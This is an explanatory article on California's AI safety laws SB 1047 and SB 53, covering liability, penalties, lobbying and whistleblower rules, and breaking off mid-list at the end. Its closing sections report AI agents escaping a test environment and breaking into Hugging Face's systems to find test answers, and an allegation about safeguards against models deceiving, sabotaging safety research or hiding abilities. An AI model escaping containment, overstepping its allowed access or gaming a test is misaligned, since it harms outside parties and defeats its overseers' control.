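# California's SB 53 and the move from developer liability to transparency after SB 1047

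## What SB 1047 would have made AI developers answer for (2024)

SB 53 is a California law that requires developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowing employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. SB 1047 would have obliged developers to take reasonable care against mass harm and let the state sue those who did not. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. How much California gave up depends on what SB 1047 contained and what the law already allowed.

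### The law that already applied

Most American lawsuits over accidental harm rest on negligence. The person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a loss. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an early draft of the bill, listed this rule as existing law. The standard is reasonable care, meaning what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is lower than the probability of the accident, P, times the size of the loss, L, or B < P × L.

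Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A company that blasts rock near houses, for example, must pay for the damage, and makers of defective products face a similar rule. Under negligence, the victim would bear the loss from an accident that happened despite good precautions.

Damages go to the injured person and depend on the size of the loss, though a court can add punitive damages for malicious or similarly grave conduct. A civil penalty goes to the state, and a statute sets the amount. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anyone who is injured can sue for negligence, but a statute may leave its enforcement to a public official. A statute that lets injured people sue under it contains a private right of action.

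Liability applies after the harm, although the prospect of paying is supposed to change behavior beforehand. Officials can enforce a testing requirement or a licence before anyone is hurt.

### Liability as a tool against catastrophe

The argument for liability is that developers who must pay for the harm they cause have a reason to look for dangers and spend money on reducing them. Developers also know their own models better than any legislator does, so they can choose the precautions, and legislators don't have to guess which tests will matter in three years.

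Liability works tolerably well for ordinary accidents but less well for catastrophes, partly because companies can go bankrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. By Hand's formula, a precaution that eliminates this risk is worth up to $100 million. But a developer worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more on the precaution. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but SB 1047 did not require it.

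Victims would also struggle to prove that a model made a difference if the attacker had built the weapon with help from textbooks and a skilled accomplice as well. Payment cannot compensate people who have been killed. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a later analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation which waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late.

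Wiener's bill combined the two approaches. It set duties that applied before and during a model's release, and it backed them with lawsuits.

### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate a day later. It applied to "covered models", which included any new model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds for operations but not the dollar minimums, which would have risen only with inflation.

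The duties all concerned "critical harm", which a covered model had to cause or "materially enable". The definition had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
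- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that this exclusion would not cover harm from a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon, even though every paper was public (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*).

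Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, which protections it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand the full one.

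Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, to the model, which matters for proving that the model caused the harm. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

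From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) or a model acting without a user's request. They could not have stopped employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks of critical harm to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punished them for doing so. This protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and would have applied even if the employer had broken no law.

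### What changed in August 2024

Several of these provisions were only weeks old when the bill passed. The July version required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and defined that phrase only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Wiener's August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care" and listed what a court should weigh in judging that care: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

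According to the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the old standard was probably stricter, but the new one offered more legal certainty because courts had centuries of precedent for it. The change also brought the bill closer to what negligence law already required.

The other large change concerned when the state could act. The final text let the attorney general sue over any violation, but allowed civil penalties only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The July text had allowed penalties for any violation, but injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat. Brookings gives the common but mistaken account that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, a change that the AI company Anthropic had asked for.

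| | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalty, from 2026 | Any violation | Only a violation that causes harm or is an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only if the model has caused harm or is an imminent threat | Any violation |
| Annual compliance document | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
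| First outside audit | 2028 | 2026 |

So the state could still go to court before anyone was hurt, but it lost the power to fine a developer for carelessness that had not yet caused harm. The usefulness of going to court early is less certain because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, and a judge might have seen little threat of that in a lapse such as a late audit.

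The bill would also have allowed penalties for harm that fell short of a critical harm. The penalty clause referred to death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft. On a literal reading, one injury would have been enough if it resulted from a breach of the bill's duties.

### The penalty, worked through

The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later violation. Earlier drafts had based the penalty on a larger amount, the cost of developing the model excluding labor.

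SB 1047 applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. If a developer had released a model just above that threshold in 2026 without safeguards that its own protocol called for, and attackers had used it to do $500 million of damage to a power grid, the attorney general would have had to prove the violation and prove that it caused the damage. The penalty could then have reached $10 million, or 2 percent of the loss. A second violation that also met the harm condition could have cost the developer up to $30 million. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

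The cap on penalties therefore rose with the size of the training run, not the size of the disaster, so it could look severe after a single injury but trivial after a catastrophe. The larger sums would have come from monetary and punitive damages, which the same section let the attorney general recover with no stated cap. Earlier drafts had described these as damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text dropped those words and did not specify who would receive the money. The penalties were to go into a state law enforcement fund.

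Two further clauses would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. A developer could not have used its terms of service to shift its liability under the bill onto customers. If a group of companies had purposely and unreasonably structured itself to limit liability, in a way that would frustrate recovery, a court was to hold its members liable together. The second clause would have helped against shell companies, but not against a developer that simply had too few assets to cover the harm.

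### Neither strict liability nor a right for victims to sue

Under SB 1047, a developer that had taken reasonable care, met its other duties under the bill and released a model without unreasonable risk would have owed nothing, even if a catastrophe followed. The bill therefore did not impose strict liability for harm, though people have often described it as a strict liability bill. Some of its paperwork duties were strict, since a developer that missed the 72-hour deadline would have broken the law whatever its excuse, but it would have been liable for the late report, not for the harm. Wiener said publicly in May 2024 that he had considered automatic liability for damage and rejected it.

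Only the attorney general could enforce the bill's duties of care, and victims had no private right of action. Employees were the only individuals who could go to court under the bill, and they could seek an injunction if their employer silenced or punished them.

Victims could still have sued for negligence, because the bill left all existing remedies in place. The bill might even have made their cases easier, since they could have used the published protocols and audit reports as evidence. Also, under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and the violation causes the kind of injury the law is meant to prevent, to someone it is meant to protect.

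### The quarrel over the liability clauses

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The fight over the bill came afterwards, mostly with venture capital firms. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

Much of the debate was about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener argued that anyone could already sue developers for negligence, and that the bill added something narrower. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed this in its August 2 letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm argued that contracts govern most uses of software, and that where there is a contract, California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. This fairly describes a customer whose business loses money, but it has little bearing on a stranger injured by a weapon, who has no contract with the developer and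 whose loss is not purely financial.

The standard of care was mostly old, as the other side argued, but the firm was right that the means of enforcing it were new. Percentage penalties, mandatory audits and court orders to shut down or delete a model all went beyond what a negligence suit offers. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion but kept the rest.

Start-ups and their backers objected more to the principle. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote to Wiener that responsibility for misuse "should rest with those who abuse these tools", as quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). It added that developers cannot predict every application. More than 140 technology companies signed a Y Combinator letter against the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI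 legislation*. The California Chamber of Commerce also wanted liability to fall on the user who meant to do harm.

Supporters answered that reasonable care never required anyone to foresee everything, and that the final text covered only harm that a model had caused or materially enabled. Calvin wrote that the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. Y Combinator's rule that only the abuser pays would also often leave damages unpaid, because someone who carries out a mass attack is unlikely to be able to pay for it and may well be dead or abroad.

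The objection was stronger for open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Brookings cited evidence that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model openly. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder to that extent, but added that ordinary negligence law might already do the same.

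The perjury provision caused the most alarm. Earlier drafts required an executive to certify compliance, including estimates of future risk, under penalty of perjury. One critic asked in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* how anyone could know that an unknown judge and jury would read such a risk the same way in ten years. Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". He was right about the law, since perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, but he still dropped the clause in August.

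Andreessen Horowitz also told Wiener that the bill would cover start-ups, because it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings counted this among the misrepresentations. The firm was literally correct about the July text, whose fine-tuning clause had no dollar floor. But the clause applied only to fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. Encode Justice, another sponsor, estimated that a model at the full threshold would cost $100 million or more, so fine-tuning at the lower threshold would have cost roughly $30 million. Few start-ups were fine-tuning on that scale, and the August amendments added the $10 million floor.

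OpenAI came out against the bill on August 21, after the amendments. In the company's letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle weapons risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. He did not object to the reasonable care standard, the penalties or the damages. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, although Kwon did question whether California's attorney general should enforce safety protocols against such weapons.

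## The veto, the expert report and the removal of liability (September 2024 to September 2025)

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and liability was not among the reasons he gave. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what models could do and how fast they were improving.

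Newsom did not mention the duty of reasonable care, the penalties or the damages. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which if anything supports liability. Opposition to the liability clauses may still have influenced him, since governors don't have to list all their reasons. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to the bill, and much of the venture capital firms' criticism had concerned its liability clauses.

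### The working group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to help California develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, based on the empirical analysis he had found missing from the bill. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

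In a December update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a round of written comments and a final report by summer. The group published the draft on March 18, 2025, received more than 60 submissions, mostly from academia, industry and civil society, and published the final version on June 17.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It started from what an earlier international report on AI safety had called the "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act on thin evidence may pass measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

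Bommasani and colleagues proposed to address this problem with rules that produce evidence. The state would make developers disclose what they know, let outsiders test the models and collect reports of incidents. Legislators could then judge whether they needed to do more. The report did not advise waiting for disasters, and pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. Its final version cited new signs of danger, such as an OpenAI model that outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

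The expert report called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know their own models best, so the state should draw on their expertise, but independent people should be able to check their claims.

### Tobacco, oil and a computer worm

Bommasani and colleagues drew much of their argument from history. They said early disclosure and independent checks would have let governments act sooner on smoking and global warming. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed scientific uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack. In the oil industry, ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company kept describing such projections as speculative.

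Their third case was the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these became much harder to fix once the network had grown. The lesson they drew for AI was to build in safety early.

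The report also covered some more positive examples. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968. This neither ruined carmakers nor made cars unaffordable, though in 1984, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws that made people wear them. Pesticide regulators combine fines with financial and technical support for farmers. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies voluntarily do more about safety and transparency than tobacco and fossil fuel companies did, and the final report acknowledged that AI companies' motives might differ from those of the other two industries.

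### The recommendations

The group wanted developers to tell the public how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. It also wanted information on how people use the models after release. It relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of 14 developers. In 2024, the developers scored an average of 31 percent for disclosing safeguards and 15 percent for disclosing effects on society.

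The group also recommended third-party assessment, because developers' own knowledge is limited. Many companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. The group favored legal protection, known as a safe harbor, for these researchers. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangerous but legal actions, such as a release that violates the company's own safety policy. It noted that extending this protection to contractors would improve accountability but cost more.

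The group borrowed the idea of adverse-event reporting from medicine and aviation. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable harms could grow later but would start short, because trivial reports had overwhelmed agencies in other fields.

Finally, the group addressed which developers the rules should cover. It accepted training compute as an easy first filter, but not as the only test. It wanted officials to be able to change the measure itself as technology changed. It advised against general thresholds based on company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and possibly dangerous model.

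### Liability in the report

Bommasani and colleagues neither rejected nor recommended liability. They discussed lawsuits mostly as what happens when legislators fail to act. They called litigation "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process" in discussing the Morris case, and described the tobacco litigation as avoidable and costly. Still, they recognized that courts provide a form of oversight when they apply negligence law to a new technology.

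In places, "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" treated disclosure as a support for liability. If developers published their safety practices and outsiders verified them, careful companies would have less to fear from lawsuits, and companies with "suspect safety practices would be most vulnerable to litigation". This works only if someone can sue, and the report conceded that transparency alone "does not guarantee accountability or redress". But it never examined whether California should change who can sue an AI developer, or for what.

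The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the tobacco case to argue for earlier disclosure. The case is at least as good a reason to make sure that people can sue, because it was litigation that finally forced the companies to reveal what they knew. The 1998 settlement between the four largest tobacco companies and 52 state and territorial attorneys general cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

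In April 2025, Weil and Arnold (2025) told the group, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that its draft barely discussed liability. They argued that uncertainty about AI risk is a reason to rely on liability, because what a company pays depends on the harm that actually occurs. They compared liability to a carbon price, writing that scientists had been clear about climate change for decades but that this knowledge had not been enough to change what fossil fuel companies did.

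Weil and Arnold also objected to a sentence in the draft suggesting that encouraging insurance might lead companies to give more weight to public safety. A company that nobody can hold liable has no reason to insure against harming others. They proposed adding "clear liability rules" to the sentence, but the final report kept the original wording. They had also asked for a warning against safe harbors that shield developers from lawsuits. The final report said that its own safe harbor was for outside researchers and took no position on one for developers. Its summary of the comments did not mention liability.

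David Evan Harris, who had reviewed the draft, criticized the omission within a week of publication. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) predicted that legislators would expect another veto if they tried liability again. That prediction was more accurate than their account of SB 1047, which overstated what the state had lost. They described the bill as a way for injured people to seek accountability, but only the attorney general could have enforced its duties of care.

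### SB 53, version by version

Wiener had dropped liability before the working group published anything. His new bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. MultiState reported some disappointment among safety advocates that the bill required neither reporting nor audits. The Senate passed this version in May with no votes against it.

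Wiener expanded the bill in July, three weeks after the final report. In his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new provisions as the working group's recommendations. Developers of the largest models would have to publish safety protocols, report on each new model and notify the attorney general of serious incidents within 15 days. MultiState reported that he ended one social media message about the changes with "No liability". Taken literally, this was too broad, because the attorney general could still seek civil penalties from developers that broke the disclosure rules. In September, his office said more precisely in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

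The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter on July 16. Its amendments, explained in the committee's *SB 53* (2025), added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Developers would also have to report imminent dangers within 24 hours and disclose whether they could shut a model down, though the bill did not require them to be able to. The committee exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million to spare start-ups.

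The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides behind closed doors whether bills go forward. It emerged on August 29 without the audits and with the revenue threshold raised to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. More cuts followed on September 5. A second committee analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, listed the changes since July. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. Instead, they would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also replaced the attorney general as the recipient of incident reports. One amendment broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold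 from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 after the July committee | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Required | Required in full only of large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million |
| Third-party assessment | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; large frontier developers describe their use of outside assessors |
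| Safe harbor for outside researchers | None | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Incident reporting | Covers any theft of model weights | Covers theft only if it leads to death or injury |
| Thresholds that officials can update | Attorney general may redefine who is covered | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |

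The Assembly passed the final text by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### The lobbying of 2025

Anthropic was the only large developer that publicly supported the bill. It had welcomed the working group's emphasis on transparency in March. In its September letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The bill would largely formalize what Anthropic and its competitors already did. Without it, the company argued, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programs.

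In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill adopted a narrower version, which lets OES accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict.

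Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to resist AI regulation in California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another super PAC, Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz also suggested that some California AI bills might unconstitutionally burden trade between states, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

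The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They objected to the $500 million cutoff, quoting the working group's warning about company-size thresholds, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. After liability for harm was removed, the debate shifted to paperwork, deadlines and trade secrets.

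The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, as had Economic Security California Action, which had said that the veto forfeited the country's best chance of regulating AI. By 2025 the sponsors were defending disclosure on its own merits. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called it "evidence-generating policy" and told the San Francisco Public Press that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be".

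### Why liability went

Woodside's argument has some force, because published safety policies would help courts judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. That supports requiring disclosure, but it doesn't justify giving up liability in exchange. SB 1047 had combined the two, and the working group never compared them. The timing also weakens this explanation. Wiener's bill already contained no liability provisions weeks before the draft report came out, so the report can explain why he added disclosure rules in July but not why liability was missing.

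The other explanation is that Newsom would not have signed a bill with liability in it, and more of the record fits this. His main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by size and cost, yet he signed SB 53, which kept the same threshold of 10^26 operations and added one for revenue. The late amendments did not follow the experts' evidence either, since they removed the audits that would have done most of the verifying. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies, advocates and academics had also taken part, that Anthropic had given technical help, and that Wiener had held discussions with the trade group TechNet.

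Observers at the time read the politics the same way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, estimated in early September that Newsom was roughly 75 percent likely to sign SB 53. Transformer listed the removal of the most controversial provision as one reason for him to sign.

The case is still circumstantial, because Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message and Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which amendment. Early in 2025, Wiener may have judged for himself what the governor would accept.

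## What SB 53 requires and how it worked in its first months (January to August 2026)

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large frontier developers to describe their precautions, follow their own description and not mislead anyone about it. It imposes no duty of care. Its opening findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which is close to the duty at the center of SB 1047, but findings only explain a law's purpose and don't create duties.

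### Who has to do what

The law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started training one. The threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, includes later fine-tuning, so a developer that improves an older model must add the computing used in both stages. Stricter requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

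Few companies clearly qualified at first. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. It is hard for outsiders to check who is covered because developers don't have to publish how much computing power a model took.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages dangers from models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out before the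 final vote, so a company can comply with a weak framework. The main change is that the state can now enforce promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. For models they use only internally, they must send OES confidential summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

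The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so much of the information developers disclose goes to the state and not the public. From January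 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

### The penalty

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

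For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether a month without a required safeguard is one violation or many.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care against critical harm | Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it |
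| Trigger for a civil penalty | A violation that causes harm or is an imminent threat to public safety | A missing document or report, a false statement or a breach of the framework |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |

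SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty before anyone is hurt, which the final text of SB 1047 allowed only if the threat was imminent. But the penalty does not grow with the damage. A developer that follows a poor framework owes nothing under SB 53 even if a catastrophe results, and one whose breach leads to $1 billion of damage owes the state at most $1 million for that breach. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover damages as well as penalties.

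Injured people cannot sue under SB 53's transparency rules. They keep whatever claims they already had, because the law does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

### Whistleblowers

Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, the state depends heavily on employees to learn whether a company is following its framework. The law protects "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even a lawful one, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation and quarterly reports to directors.

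If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Early drafts protected whistleblowing by any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in early September 2025 narrowed this, and two groups that had supported the early drafts told the San Francisco Public Press they were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would reach the required scale. LawAI similarly noted that the threshold of more than 50 deaths, as worded, would exclude a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

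Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protection unfairly against the companies. Gandhi said the sponsors also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. That fear is a weaker reason for narrow coverage because SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to journalists. It protects only reports to officials and within the company, and whistleblower reports to the state are exempt from the public records law.

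SB 53 protects warnings about a risk before any harm occurs, so the Public Press was wrong to list it as giving no protection at that stage. LawAI explained that California's older labor law also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company has broken its framework, but might not be when warning about a dangerous release that broke no rule.

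It is unclear how many employees SB 53 protects from retaliation. LawAI thought a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only part of the safety team. Either reading probably excludes contractors, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a lawsuit by the employee is the larger deterrent.

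### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, just after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

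OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

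Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also worked on SB 1047, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. OpenAI could also have changed the rule by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. However, the exception for good faith and reasonableness applies only to false statements, so if a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, an honest misreading would not excuse a failure to follow it, though it might reduce the penalty.

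The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

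Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Whether OpenAI also had to tell the state depended on the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
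- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
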